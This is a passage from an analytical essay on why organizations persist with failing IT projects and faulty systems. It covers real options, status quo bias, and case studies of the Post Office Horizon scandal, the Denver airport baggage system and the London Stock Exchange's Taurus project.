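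An organization that stops may have to pay again if it changes its mind. O'Brien and Folta (2009) point out that a firm that leaves an industry must repeat its entry costs to return, so it may do better to stay when conditions could improve. If the organization dismissed the records team and later needed the system, it might have to buy some of the same knowledge twice. The $60 million already spent would then matter to the decision, but only through the cost of replacing what it bought. Pausing may be cheaper than continuing or stopping. Drummond says that after the 2008 financial crisis, many builders mothballed half-finished apartment blocks until prices recovered.

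### When the organization does not stop

The first stage is worth $12.4 million only to an organization that will stop if the news is bad. Suppose it stops with probability s, and otherwise spends the last $32 million on a system that doesn't work. The value of starting, in millions of dollars, becomes:

12.4 − 22.4 × (1 − s)

The stage pays only if s exceeds about 45 percent. If the organization never stops, the stage is worth −$10 million, the same as full commitment.

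*Examining Real Options Exercise Decisions in Information Technology Investments* (Khan, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey that gives a rough idea of s. It asked 310 IT professionals to choose between abandoning a poorly performing project and gambling on it. Abandoning had the better expected result, and 78.4 percent chose it for a small project, but only 56.1 percent did for a large one. The next table also uses two figures for the records system's board, which had to hear a warning, believe it and agree to act.

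| Who decides | Chance of stopping after bad news | Value of the first stage if the test is always right | Value if it is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organization that always stops | 100% | +$12.4 million | +$6.0 million |
| Respondents to Khan and colleagues, small project | 78.4% | +$7.6 million | +$2.5 million |
| Respondents to Khan and colleagues, large project | 56.1% | +$2.6 million | −$1.0 million |
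| The board, with perfect reporting | 25% | −$4.4 million | −$6.0 million |
| The board, with no improvements | 6% | −$8.7 million | −$9.0 million |
| An organization that never stops | 0% | −$10.0 million | −$10.0 million |

With the less accurate test, s must exceed about 63 percent. The survey probably overstates how readily organizations stop, because the respondents were not risking their careers and did not need anyone else to agree.

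*Stage-Gate Escalation* is a study of the former handset maker Sony Ericsson, which funded projects in stages to limit early commitment and give itself repeated chances to stop. In the early stages, uncertainty made it hard to show that a business case was wrong. Better information became available later, but by then people were concentrating on completion and were less inclined to update the case. When they did revise a case downward, the attention this attracted seemed to make cancellation less likely.

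*Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) argues that the danger of real options leading to escalation lies mainly outside unregulated for-profit organizations. California's child support system fits that view but Sony Ericsson does not, although one company is little evidence against a general claim.

Managers may also start to see options only when they need a reason to continue. Tiwana and colleagues studied managers at 88 large firms and found that they valued real options when a project's measurable benefits were low but overlooked them when those benefits were high, according to Iowa State University's *Getting real about biz options* (2007). Looking for options only after the obvious case for a project has failed makes some sense, but a manager trying to justify an old decision would do the same.

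Considering options from the start may have a different effect. In several studies, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the initial information about a project in a real-options format. Participants later saw new information as more negative and more important, which should make them more willing to stop. Khan and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Denison, in which graduate students who explicitly considered real options escalated less than those who used only a standard calculation of discounted benefits and costs.

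### Rational for whom

In *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, Desai and Chulkov (2009) divide the causes of escalation by who benefits. They call escalation irrational when it harms both the manager and the organization, and they include self-justification, the sunk-cost effect and the pull of a nearby goal among its irrational causes. A manager who continues a project to protect their own reputation acts rationally but harms the organization. Continuing a project to learn more or keep options open can be rational for the organization.

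They add that an organization comparing several technologies, of which it will keep only one, may do best to try the risky one with the highest possible reward first. If it started with a safe one that worked, it might never try the risky one. An organization that follows this strategy will often carry on after bad news, so it will look as though it is escalating.

Desai and Chulkov doubt that errors of judgment can explain all escalation, because as many as 40 percent of IT projects escalate. That figure gives their argument little support, since it comes from the auditor survey, in which Keil and colleagues accepted that escalation is sometimes warranted but focused on cases an auditor considered unwarranted.

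### Stopping too early and stopping too late

An organization can err by stopping a project that would have succeeded or by continuing one that will fail. For the records system, stopping wrongly gives up $60 million and continuing wrongly wastes $40 million. In Chulkov's simulations, waiting for more information saved enough good projects to outweigh the extra money spent on bad ones.

Organizations rarely learn that they stopped a good project, because nobody finishes it. *If at first you don’t succeed, then what?* (Drummond, 2009) recounts a case in which BP did find out that stopping would have been a mistake. In 1961, BP was drilling in the Libyan desert in partnership with the entrepreneur Bunker Hunt. After three apparently dry wells, BP told the rig superintendent to stop and come home. He drilled another ten feet for luck and struck one of the world's largest oil fields.

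Drummond considers BP's order to stop drilling technically correct, because the chance of finding oil falls with each dry well. If the superintendent had obeyed at once, BP would have recorded a third dry well and probably never known what it had missed. But his luck does not make continuing to drill a good policy. Drummond observes that if the extra ten feet had been dry, the superintendent might have been tempted to drill another ten, and then another.

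Organizations learn more about continuing projects too long than about cancelling them too early, because only the first error is easy to see. Suppose an organization continues 100 projects that each have a 30 percent chance of success, and cancels 100 similar ones. Everyone can see the 70 or so failures among the projects it continued. About 30 of the cancelled projects would have succeeded, but nobody knows which. Managers who review this record will find many cases of escalation and almost no premature cancellations, and may conclude that they should cancel more projects.

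Chulkov and Desai (2008) warn in *Escalation and premature termination in MIS projects* that organizations may end valuable projects by mistaking them for cases of escalation. A budget limit can also lead people to end a valuable project. In experiments by Heath in 1995, described in Drummond's 2015 lecture, people cut their investment as they reached the limit, even when the project was still worth finishing.

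### Judging persistence at the time

A decision to continue a project should be judged only by what people knew and had arranged when they made it. At that point, the organization should expect to learn something that could change its decision. For the records system, it would need to name the test, its cost and the date of the result. A request for more time would not be enough, because it does not specify what the organization will learn.

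The organization should also state, before the result arrives, which result will end the project. Drummond calls it a "death march" when managers keep resetting targets, deadlines and quitting points to postpone the inevitable. The stopping condition also has to cover an inconclusive result. Otherwise, if the first $8 million test were inconclusive, the organization could treat that money as sunk and use the same calculation to justify a second test, and then a third.

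In autumn 1997, California's officials wanted extra months for their child support system. Using that time to gather information could have been sensible if they had also said what finding would lead them to cancel.

*Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* argues that making the best use of options requires flexible timing when returns are volatile. A fixed condition limits that flexibility. An organization with a record of stopping bad projects can safely keep some of it, but one that usually carries on would probably use it to delay.

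Someone must also be free to act on the condition, which means receiving the result, having the authority to stop the project and not suffering for doing so. The records system's manager, who would lose $300,000 in future earnings by cancelling, is a poor choice. Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, found that firms that drop projects during development tend to decide on funding in sequence, have dedicated portfolio managers and reward efficient abandonment. These arrangements probably help, though firms already willing to stop projects may be the ones that adopt them.

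Chulkov accepts that his argument fails when managers gain from continuing or do not bear the full consequences of a mistake. He suggests that a simpler rule may then be a useful safeguard, which is to ignore the option and stop when finishing has a negative expected value. The records system's board should spend the first $8 million if it can be relied on to stop after bad news, but not if it has only a 6 percent chance of stopping.

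## Why organizations keep a faulty system in service

While the board has been deciding whether to fund a replacement for the records system, staff have kept using the old one without needing the board's permission. An unfinished project that needs new money stops if the board cannot agree to fund it, but a system in service keeps running even if the board cannot agree or nobody raises the subject. The board can approve its maintenance costs each year as a routine budget item.

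Suppose that each year there is a 50 percent chance that someone puts the old system's faults on the board's agenda, a 50 percent chance that the board then accepts that the system should go, and a 50 percent chance that it can then agree on what to do instead. The chance of removal in any year would be 12.5 percent, so removal would take eight years on average. Requiring the board to review the system every year would cut the average to four years. If the system also lost its funding unless the board renewed it, disagreement would end its use.

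Past spending is unlikely to be the main reason an organization keeps an old system, because Roth and colleagues found that the sunk-cost effect, in which people keep using something because they paid for it, weakens with time after the payment. Upgrades and retraining can renew the effect, but an organization that still uses a system it bought 15 years ago probably has another reason. That reason may be status quo bias, a tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one.

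### Experiments on the status quo

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 economics, business and public policy students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one, the student had inherited money and could put it into a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read that they had inherited cash, while others read that a significant part of the inheritance was already in one of the four investments and that taxes and fees for changing it would be insignificant.

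Among students who inherited cash, 32 percent chose municipal bonds. The share was 47 percent among those who inherited the bonds and 21 percent among those who inherited one of the other investments. In 31 of the questionnaire's 54 comparisons of this kind, an option was significantly more popular as the status quo than as an alternative. At the 10 percent significance level used, chance alone would produce about five such results.

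They summarized the results in two equations, where N is the share of people who would choose an option if none of the options were the status quo:

Share choosing it when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × N

Share choosing it when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × N

| Share who would choose the option afresh | Share who choose it as the status quo | Share who choose it when another option is the status quo |
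|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 8% |
| 30% | 42% | 25% |
| 50% | 59% | 42% |
| 70% | 75% | 58% |
| 90% | 92% | 75% |

An option that about 40 percent of people would choose in a new decision can therefore get half the votes if it is already in place, and unpopular options gain the most. If only 10 percent of the organization's managers would buy the old records system today, the equations imply that 25 percent would vote to keep it.

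Another question measured this preference in money. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older office building and a newer, better located one, with the new landlord paying the moving costs. Students in the old building would on average give up the equivalent of 10.1 percent of the rent to move to the new one. Students in the new building wanted a 22.4 percent reduction to move to the old one. If the true difference in value is halfway between, at 16.25 percent, students in the old building put it at only 62 percent of its true size.

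The students were not paid according to their choices, and most had little time to think. But the main result has held up. *Revisiting status quo bias* describes two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants, that repeated four of the original scenarios and found strong support for the bias in three.

The results were less consistent when students made the first choice themselves. In four versions of a question about leasing aircraft, students chose a fleet for one year and then, after a new economic forecast, chose again for the next. In the clearest version, 87 percent leased a large fleet if the first forecast was good, but only 66 percent did so if the same good forecast followed a bad year. Two of the four versions showed no significant effect, and in one of those the differences were in the opposite direction from the one expected.

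Samuelson and Zeckhauser also point out that people who repeat a choice are not necessarily biased. In one version, 79 percent of students kept the same fleet after the forecast turned from good to bad, but some may have thought it was the best fleet in any conditions. To show bias, researchers need to compare people who already have an option with similar people choosing for the first time.

Harvard University employees tended to keep their health insurance plans when new ones became available. In 1980, 62 percent of enrolled employees had a Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan. Several new plans were added over the following years, and by 1986 newcomers mostly chose other plans. Among employees aged 21 to 31, only 6.4 percent of those who had joined in 1985 or 1986 were in the standard Blue Cross plan, compared with 27.4 percent of those who had joined before 1980. Among those aged 52 to 61, the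 shares were 24.7 and 50.0 percent. Fewer than 4 percent of employees changed plans in each of the last two years studied. Longer-serving employees would have had to switch more than ten times as often for their choices to resemble those of newcomers.

### Good and bad reasons to stay

The Harvard comparison does not separate bias from the practical drawbacks of switching. Unlike a newcomer to the area, an employee who left Blue Cross for one of the new plans might have to give up a trusted doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its own plan in 1985, which let people keep their choice of doctor, 466 employees moved to it from the standard plan. They may have wanted to avoid losing their doctors, or they may have preferred something familiar.

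An organization faces the same costs on a larger scale. To replace the records system, it has to convert old files, retrain staff, rebuild links to other software and perhaps run both systems together for months. These are future costs, so the forward-looking rule counts them. Uncertainty about the new system can also justify keeping the old one. Managers know the old system's faults and may have learned to work around them, but they will discover the new system's faults only after people start using it.

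An organization can even have good reason not to study the alternatives. If an evaluation costs $1 million and has a 5 percent chance of finding a change worth $10 million, its expected value is −$500,000. The organization should skip it until something raises that chance enough, such as a serious fault or the end of the supplier's support. If it never re-estimates the chance, it won't notice when an evaluation becomes worthwhile.

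Loss aversion, the greater weight people give to losses than to equal gains, is harder to defend. Suppose a replacement would save staff time worth $10 million but lack features worth $5 million, making it $5 million better than the old system. If managers treat the missing features as a loss and multiply their value by the factor of 2.25 used earlier, the loss counts as $11.25 million. That exceeds the $10 million gain, so they keep the old system. A manager who started with the new system would count the extra staff time as the loss and refuse to switch to the old one.

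Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a preference for the status quo even in questions that did not describe gains or losses, so loss aversion is probably only part of the explanation. They also discuss regret, which people tend to feel more strongly when a bad result comes from something they did than when they did nothing. A manager who approves a replacement that loses a day's records will feel responsible, and colleagues will probably agree that the manager is to blame. If the old system loses the same records, the loss may seem like one more fault in a system that everyone already complains about.

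People can keep using a system out of habit, without judging whether it is any good. A clerk who has opened the same program every morning for ten years does not compare it with alternatives. Some habits save people the effort of needlessly deciding again, and retraining costs money. But the clerk's ease with the old system also makes it look better than a new one the clerk has not practiced with as much.

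### Studies of users and IT managers

In 2009, Kim and Kankanhalli brought status quo bias into research on information systems to explain why people resist a new system when switching has drawbacks, including the loss of skills suited to the old way of working. Polites and Karahanna (2012), in *Shackled to the Status Quo*, added habit to the explanation. They define inertia as attachment to an existing system and persistence in using it despite better alternatives or incentives to change.

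Researchers studied students at an American university who shared files by e-mail for group projects, at a time when several instructors wanted them to use Google Docs. In spring 2008, 603 students answered questions about their current method. Two weeks later, 556 of them read about Google Docs, visited its website and answered more questions. The researchers analyzed answers from 334 students who mainly used e-mail.

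Students reported more inertia if they had a stronger e-mail habit, had put more effort into their current method, or expected switching to take more effort. Inertia had a standardized total effect of −0.38 on the intention to use Google Docs, so a student one standard deviation higher on inertia would have an intention about 0.38 standard deviations lower. Thinking Google Docs better than e-mail and thinking it easy to use each had a positive effect of 0.40.

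Inertia added less to the prediction once the model included students' opinions of Google Docs, raising the share of variation in intentions it explained from 64 to 67 percent. Polites and Karahanna interpret the overlap between inertia and these opinions as evidence that inert users talk themselves into a low opinion of the new system. Low opinions could also have caused the inertia, since students who thought little of Google Docs had less reason to give up e-mail, and the researchers measured both in the same questionnaire. They did not measure whether students later acted on their intentions.

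Pressure from others had more influence on students with more inertia. An organization might therefore persuade reluctant users more easily through colleagues and supervisors than by listing the new system's advantages. But reluctant users are only part of the problem, because they can't keep using a system that the organization has switched off.

In *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement*, Furneaux and Wade (2017) applied protection motivation theory, which psychologists developed to explain how people respond to threats, to the risks organizations face in replacing an obsolete system. In their survey of 112 senior information systems managers, those who saw more risk in replacing a system were less inclined to plan its replacement. Replacement risks were greater where the organization had invested more in the system and where the system was more complex.

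Their earlier theoretical paper, *The end of the information system life* (2010), had also proposed that past investment, how deeply a system was embedded in the organization and a tendency to imitate others would discourage organizations from replacing a system. In a survey they published in 2011, senior managers at American and Canadian organizations were more likely to intend to replace a system that lacked needed capabilities, had limited support available or was poorly integrated with other systems.

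The link between investment and risk means that past spending can matter for reasons other than regret over the money. An organization that has spent heavily on a system has probably adapted it, connected it to other software and built procedures around it, and replacing the system can disrupt all of these. A manager who says "we have too much invested in this system" may be describing the sunk-cost error or a real engineering problem. The surveys do not show which, and managers who wanted to keep a system for other reasons may also have rated the risks of replacing it as higher.

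Much of this research has the same problem. *Examining the use of status quo bias perspective in IS research* reviews studies that followed Kim and Kankanhalli and concludes that researchers mostly analyzed rational costs and benefits, although the theory is mainly about bias. Resisting a system because it is hard to learn could reflect good judgment as easily as bias.

### What a failed replacement does to the old system

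An organization that cancels a replacement has less money for the next attempt. If it can spend $20 million a year on new systems, the $60 million spent on the records project was three years of that budget. Managers may also have postponed repairs to the old system because they expected to retire it soon.

The failure also affects how the board judges the next proposal. Suppose the board approved the first replacement at $50 million, believing it had a 70 percent chance of producing the $100 million benefit. The organization cancels it, and someone proposes another for $50 million. The board has just watched a project double in cost, so it now puts the chance of success at 40 percent.

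| Proposal | Chance of success | Cost | Benefit if it works | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First replacement, as approved | 70% | $50 million | $100 million | +$20 million |
| Second replacement, soon after the failure | 40% | $50 million | $100 million | −$10 million |
| Second replacement, after the old system has deteriorated | 40% | $50 million | $130 million | +$2 million |
| The same, but the old system has also become harder to replace | 40% | $60 million | $130 million | −$8 million |

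Rejecting the second proposal may be sensible, because the first failure is evidence about the organization's ability to carry out such projects. That evidence is weaker if the new proposal avoids what went wrong, for instance by replacing one department's records at a time. A board that remembers only that the first attempt failed would reject the new proposal whether or not it avoided the earlier mistakes.

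As the old system deteriorates, the people who understand it may retire, and each temporary repair can make it more complicated. Furneaux and Wade's finding about complexity suggests that managers would then see replacement as riskier. An organization can therefore become more dissatisfied with a system each year without becoming more willing to replace it.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The UK Post Office's Horizon system shows how an organization can also build up liabilities by not admitting a fault. Horizon handles transactions and accounts in post office branches. ICL, a Fujitsu company, developed it in a larger project that included a card for paying welfare benefits. The government dropped the card in May 1999, but the Post Office went ahead with automating its branches.

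Most Post Office branches belong to subpostmasters, who run them as their own businesses and had to repay any shortfall. Faults in Horizon could make the accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

In August 2010, a Post Office manager named Rod Ismay wrote an internal paper for senior colleagues, *Horizon – Response to Challenges Regarding Systems Integrity*. It defended the system and advised against an independent review. Ismay warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court and that, if it seemed to doubt its own system, "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed." He said this would also raise a question for the Court of Appeal about past prosecutions and imprisonments.

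Ismay was writing about the real future consequences of admitting a fault, so the sunk-cost effect does not describe his reasoning well. Each new conviction made those consequences worse by adding another case that the Post Office might have to reopen. An organization in this position has a stronger motive to defend its system each year, even if the evidence against it is also growing.

In July 2013, the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, had given expert evidence without disclosing faults he knew about in the Horizon accounting system. The Post Office still defended Horizon in a civil case brought by 555 claimants. In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled against the Post Office. He found that faults had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version of Horizon "was not remotely robust." The public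 inquiry concluded in the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate."

The Post Office could have prevented most of this harm without switching Horizon off, because insisting that the system's records proved theft did far more damage than keeping it in the branches. It could have told courts and subpostmasters about the faults and stopped relying on disputed figures while Fujitsu repaired the system. Fraser found that the version introduced in 2017 was much better than its predecessors.

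Replacing Horizon has also gone badly. The Post Office abandoned an attempt to move the system from Fujitsu's data centers to Amazon's cloud service. It also began developing its own replacement, New Branch IT, which was due by the time Fujitsu's contract ended in March 2025. By 2024, the estimated cost had risen from about £180 million to £1.1 billion, and the work was years behind schedule. After a strategic review, the Post Office gave up building the system itself and in 2025 began looking for suppliers of existing commercial software. It also extended Fujitsu's contract, so branches were still using Horizon more than five years after the High Court judgment.

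By then, status quo bias was a poor explanation for keeping Horizon. The Post Office had publicly committed to replacing the system and had spent heavily on trying, but it could not remove the software without giving thousands of branches another way to serve customers and keep accounts. Its earlier refusal to acknowledge the faults is a better example of biased or self-interested judgment, though self-interest explains Ismay's paper at least as well as bias does.

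### Testing for bias

Even unbiased managers would keep many systems for a long time, because replacements are expensive and a few run to several times their budget. A system's age therefore does not show whether bias kept it in service. Unbiased managers would accept a replacement if the improvement covered the cost and risk of switching, whereas biased managers would require a larger improvement.

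The office experiment gives a rough idea of how much higher a chance of success the board would require. Suppose the records replacement has a 50 percent chance of success. Its expected benefit is then $50 million, which is more than the $40 million still to pay, so the organization should finish it. If the board valued the improvement at only 62 percent of its true worth, as the students did with the better building, the expected benefit would seem to be $31 million, and the board would keep the old system. It would finish the replacement only if the chance of success were above 64 percent, instead of 40 percent.

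Once a replacement is under way, the completion effect favors finishing it, so the same board might be too slow both to start replacing a system and to abandon the attempt. Nobody has measured the two effects together in an organization. The 62 percent figure comes from students thinking about office rents, so it is better evidence of how the bias would work than of how large it would be.

An organization can test its judgment by reversing the choice. Its managers could imagine that the new system was already in service and that someone was proposing to go back to the old one, with the same cost and risk of switching. If they would refuse that move too, switching costs alone might explain both refusals, so they should set those costs aside and say which system they would prefer. If one group of managers is told that the old system is in place and another is told that the new one is, and each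 group prefers the system it was told is in place, the organization has evidence of bias like that in the original experiments.

Even if the managers are right not to replace the system, repairing it may be better than leaving it as it is. Suppose a $10 million repair has a 90 percent chance of delivering $40 million of the improvement. Its expected net value is $26 million, compared with $10 million for finishing the replacement at a 50 percent chance of success. A board that compares the replacement only with doing nothing would overlook the repair, which is the best of the three options.

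The calculation also has to include costs that the organization does not pay. Suppose a working replacement would be worth $100 million to the organization and would also spare the public $30 million in losses from errors in the old records system. At a 35 percent chance of success, finishing the replacement has an expected value of −$5 million to the organization but +$5.5 million when the public's losses are included. The Post Office made subpostmasters repay false shortfalls that Horizon had reported, so for years its accounts would have made the system look cheaper to keep than it was.

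## How failing projects are stopped

Before an organization can stop a failing project, someone has to establish that it is failing. Most failing projects slip by a few weeks or a few percent at a time, and each new estimate looks reasonable next to the one before.

The launch of Taurus, the London Stock Exchange's share system, slipped this way. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*, the Exchange first planned to launch it in October 1991. In January 1991 it postponed the launch by six months, to April 1992, and in May 1991 it added another month. In October 1991, after a review by the consultants Coopers & Lybrand, it moved the launch to May 1993, 19 months after the original date.

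The same thing can happen to a budget. The organization approved the records system at $50 million and now expects to spend $100 million. The estimate could have risen in four steps of about 19 percent each, to $59 million, $71 million, $84 million and then $100 million. In that case, a rule that made the board reconsider whenever an estimate rose more than 20 percent above the previous one would never have applied. If the rule had compared each estimate with the original budget instead, it would have applied at the second step.

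Managers can also change what the project is supposed to do. In 1994 Denver officials cut the required capacity of each line in their new airport's automated baggage system from 65 bags a minute to 30. Lowering a target can be sensible, but a system that meets the lower target can then be mistaken for a success. Redirecting a project is also ambiguous, because it counts as de-escalation but the people responsible can describe it as the next phase of the plan. They are then more willing to agree to the change, but it is harder for anyone to learn that the original decision was a mistake.

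*Early termination of failing projects* cites a 1984 study by Northcraft and Wolf, who found that escalation was not a problem when decision-makers had clear financial information. The board of the records system can't rely on such information, because the 30 percent estimate of the chance of success is disputed and the remaining cost may rise again.

### Who starts the process

Keil and Robey asked their 42 auditors what had turned troubled software projects around. The auditors judged the importance of twelve factors from earlier research and described who had acted and what they had done. No factor always turned a project around. In most cases, senior managers, internal auditors or external consultants triggered the change.

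These people usually work above the project team or outside it, which fits the earlier finding that a second route to the board helps more than a single reliable person in the reporting chain. But the people interviewed were auditors, and auditors might have played a part in the cases they described. They would also have heard less about projects that a team quietly corrected itself, so outsiders probably matter less than they appear to in the interviews.

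Keil and Robey also found that projects looked different during de-escalation than during escalation, so an organization can't assume that reversing whatever got it into trouble will get it out. Some organizations turned projects around by managing existing resources better, and others by adding or cutting resources. Adding people or money may look just like further escalation until the results arrive.

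### The Denver baggage system

Montealegre and Keil (2000), in *De-Escalating Information Technology Projects*, studied the baggage system at Denver International Airport to see how an organization abandons a failing course of action. They divided the process into four phases: recognizing the problem, re-examining the current course, searching for an alternative and carrying out an exit.

Denver planned to open the airport in October 1993. One consulting firm warned in April 1990 that there was too little time to build an automated baggage system for the whole airport, but proposed no alternative. In August a second firm, Breier Neidle Patrone Associates (BNP), compared five systems and gave the same warning. The city chose ordinary tugs and carts, which are small tractors that pull trailers of bags.

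The city reversed that decision in July 1991. GAO's *Denver International Airport* (1995), a chronology by the auditors who work for the US Congress, explains that the city's aviation director wanted a common system for all three concourses. Baggage experts from United and American Airlines had assured him a contractor could finish it on time. Computers would send thousands of small carts along miles of track between the terminal and the aircraft. In May 1992 the city awarded the contract to BAE Automated Systems for $195.6 million. MIT Sloan Management Review gives $175.6 million, and the difference matches a $20 million contract BAE had signed the previous December to begin work.

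The city kept receiving warnings, as GAO's chronology shows.

| Date | Warning | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| August 1990 | BNP advises against automating the whole airport | Chose tugs and carts |
| November 1991 | Airlines point out that the master schedule has the baggage system finishing in mid-1994 | Signed the first BAE contract a month later |
| February 1992 | Several airlines doubt the system is feasible and ask the city to wait | Awarded the full contract in May |
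| August 1993 | A city engineer expects testing to last until the end of January 1994 | Kept a December 1993 opening date until October |
| February 1994 | The first large-scale test fails | Postponed the opening from March to May |
| May 1994 | A new consultant, Logplan, recommends a conventional system until the automated one works | Decided in July to build one |

Only the first and last warnings led Denver to choose a different system. Both came from consultants who offered a specific alternative, although that may not be why the city listened. At the time of the first warning, in 1990, the city had no contract to abandon, and by the last, in 1994, it was obvious that the automated system did not work. That April, officials invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags. The reporters saw clothes and other belongings lying under the tracks, and Mayor Wellington Webb soon postponed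 the airport's opening indefinitely.

The delay had also become expensive. GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994) shows that until the end of 1993, income from the city's old airport, Stapleton, covered the costs of both airports. Debt payments on the new one began on January 1, 1994. The airport system then lost an average of $13.35 million a month for six months, and GAO expected losses of $18.75 million a month after that. Officials announced the first two delays, in March and October 1993, before the deficits began, and decided to build a fallback seven months after they began.

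The second phase is re-examining the course, and the city hired Logplan to do this in May 1994. Faced with the debt payments, officials shifted from asking how to make the automated system work to asking how to open the airport. Logplan recommended testing the automated system in smaller parts and building a conventional system to use in the meantime.

The third phase was the search for an alternative. A conventional system was attractive under the forward-looking rule. Officials expected it to cost $51 million, which was less than three months of deficits, so it was worth building if it let the airport open three months sooner. BAE still had 72 tasks to finish before it could begin the next tests, and nobody knew how long they would take. When the city signed a contract for the conventional system in September, the estimate had risen to $63 million, which was still less than three and a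 half months of deficits.

This calculation left out the airlines' costs. The city estimated that tugs and carts would get bags to the aircraft in 20 to 25 minutes, but United thought bags could take up to 50 minutes to reach its most remote gates. United also said it would need 600 baggage workers on top of the 1,100 it employed at Stapleton. United had been the first airline to commission an automated system from BAE, for its own concourse, and it tried to block the city's plan.

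Webb had not prepared United for the change, so the fourth phase, the exit, began with an argument. In September 1994 the city, United and BAE agreed that United would deal directly with BAE on a simpler automated system for United's concourse. The changes would cost the city about $35 million. In November the city released BAE from its obligation to serve every concourse.

The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late. United used the automated system for outbound bags, while the other two concourses used tugs and carts. The cost of baggage handling had risen from about $195 million to more than $290 million. GAO had estimated that the delay would cost the airport and the airlines about $360 million, including the cost of the conventional system.

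City officials called the tugs and carts a "temporary" fix and a future backup for the automated system. This let them change course without admitting that the airport-wide system had been a mistake. But the backup outlasted the automated system. About a year after the opening, United shut down part of its automated system because bags kept missing their destinations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Close Part of Denver Airport's New Baggage System*. AP's *United Will Abandon Troubled Baggage System in Denver* (2005) reports that United, then trying to leave bankruptcy, decided to give up the rest by the end of that year.

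United expected to save $1 million a month in maintenance by no longer using the system, according to The New York Times. Its lease still required it to pay the city, which owned the system, $60 million a year until 2025. Unless United could renegotiate the lease, it would owe that money whether or not it used the system, so only maintenance and other running costs should have affected the decision. The 1994 compromise had ended the airport-wide project, but part of the system stayed in service for another ten years.

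Keil and Montealegre later found that the four phases also fit Taurus. This is weak support for the model, because any organization that stops a project for a reason has to notice a problem, think about it, choose an alternative and carry it out. Both cases also involve projects that people eventually stopped. The model describes what they did, but does not predict whether or when an organization will move from one phase to the next.

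### Setting conditions and holding back money

Before anyone has a failure to defend, an organization can decide what would make it stop a project. In Simonson and Staw's 1992 comparison of remedies, one of the methods that reduced commitment was setting a minimum target and changing policy if results fell below it. The participants were playing a role and the experimenters set the target, whereas in a real project the people who set the target can usually change it.

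The stopping condition for the records system should also compare the remaining cost with the chance of success, because a limit on total spending could end a project that is still worth finishing. With a 70 percent chance, for instance, the organization should stop only if finishing would cost more than $70 million.

Staged funding gives the board regular occasions to apply such a condition, but its value depends on the board's willingness to stop the project. Taurus may be an example. In 1991 the Exchange's board approved money until March 1993, and the project ended that month. The funding limit may have forced a decision, but the chief executive, Peter Rawlins, had been working toward cancellation since the previous December.

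Rawlins had already started to hold money back. In the autumn of 1992, the project manager asked for 18 more consultants and Rawlins replied, "No more staff and no more money." The refusal limited further losses while he found out how bad things were, and it showed others that he had doubts. But refusing staff may cause a sound project to fail, and the failure would then seem to confirm the doubts.

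Paying to get past an obstacle can be just as misleading. *De-Escalating IT Projects*, an article on managing runaway projects, describes a British local council building an electronic purchasing system. During testing, the vendor demanded another £150,000 to redesign the software. The council paid, and work continued until the problems came back and development stopped. Before paying the full amount, the council could have asked the vendor to show that the redesign solved the problem.

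### New managers and separate reviewers

A new manager has no earlier decision to justify, but experiments on changing the person responsible have had mixed results. One possible reason is that a new manager may doubt a project and still let it continue, as Rawlins did with Taurus. He became chief executive in November 1989, after the Exchange had agreed on the design, and he said he doubted the project from the start, but he did not stop it for more than three years.

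When he asked about Taurus, colleagues told him it was in good hands and he should leave it alone. He believed the Exchange had hired him to reform the organization, so he concentrated on that. A newcomer may therefore be free of guilt over a project but have other priorities, know too little to challenge the people in charge, or need their support for something else. Replacing a manager also loses some of the organization's knowledge of the project. Replacement is likely to work better if the organization asks the new manager to decide whether to continue the project and sets a date for the answer.

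A less drastic remedy is to keep the manager but ask someone else to review the project. The reviewer has to be independent of the project in practice. When Coopers & Lybrand reviewed Taurus in August 1991, a Coopers partner was also overseeing the project full time. The firm concluded that Taurus was feasible but could not launch before April 1993. In October 1992 Rawlins commissioned a review from a different firm, Andersen Consulting, which reported in December that the system was "not designed, let alone built" and would take another three years.

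Andersen looked at the project more than a year after Coopers did and had more evidence of trouble, so the difference does not prove that Coopers was biased in 1991. In early 1993 another senior Coopers partner examined Taurus and broadly agreed with Andersen. He estimated that it needed at least 15 more months of development and a year of testing.

### Paying for an independent audit

An outside audit is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. In the earlier example, the board put the chance of success at 50 percent, and the auditor warned about 80 percent of failing projects and 20 percent of successful ones. Without an audit, the board expects to gain $10 million by continuing. With one, the auditor gives no warning half the time, and the board then puts the chance of success at 80 percent and expects to gain $40 million by continuing. The other half of the time, the auditor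 gives a warning, and the board stops and gains nothing. The expected gain with an audit is therefore $20 million, so the audit is worth $10 million before its fee.

The audit is worth $5 million if the board acts on only half of the warnings, and nothing if it never acts on them. Failure to act on warnings is common. *Partners or opponents* (2019) examines ten cases in which managers did not respond to internal auditors' warnings, although giving such warnings was part of the auditors' job.

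The outside reviews of Denver and Taurus changed what happened, partly because someone already wanted them to. Rawlins decided to stop Taurus after reading Andersen's report. He then hired Coopers, the firm running the project, because he expected the board to dismiss his view unless Coopers agreed. In Denver, Logplan's advice made it respectable to propose tugs and carts for an airport that was meant to be the world's most advanced. A manager who wants to continue a project can also commission a review to support that choice, so a board should look at who chose the reviewer and what the reviewer was asked.

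*De-Escalating IT Projects* suggests appointing outside advisers before a project runs into trouble. That way, the organization doesn't depend on a worried manager to invite criticism, and the manager can't choose a sympathetic firm once trouble starts. The article presents this as one step in a model of good practice but does not test it. Even advisers appointed early may hope for more work and so avoid upsetting the people who hire them.

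### Making failure easier to admit

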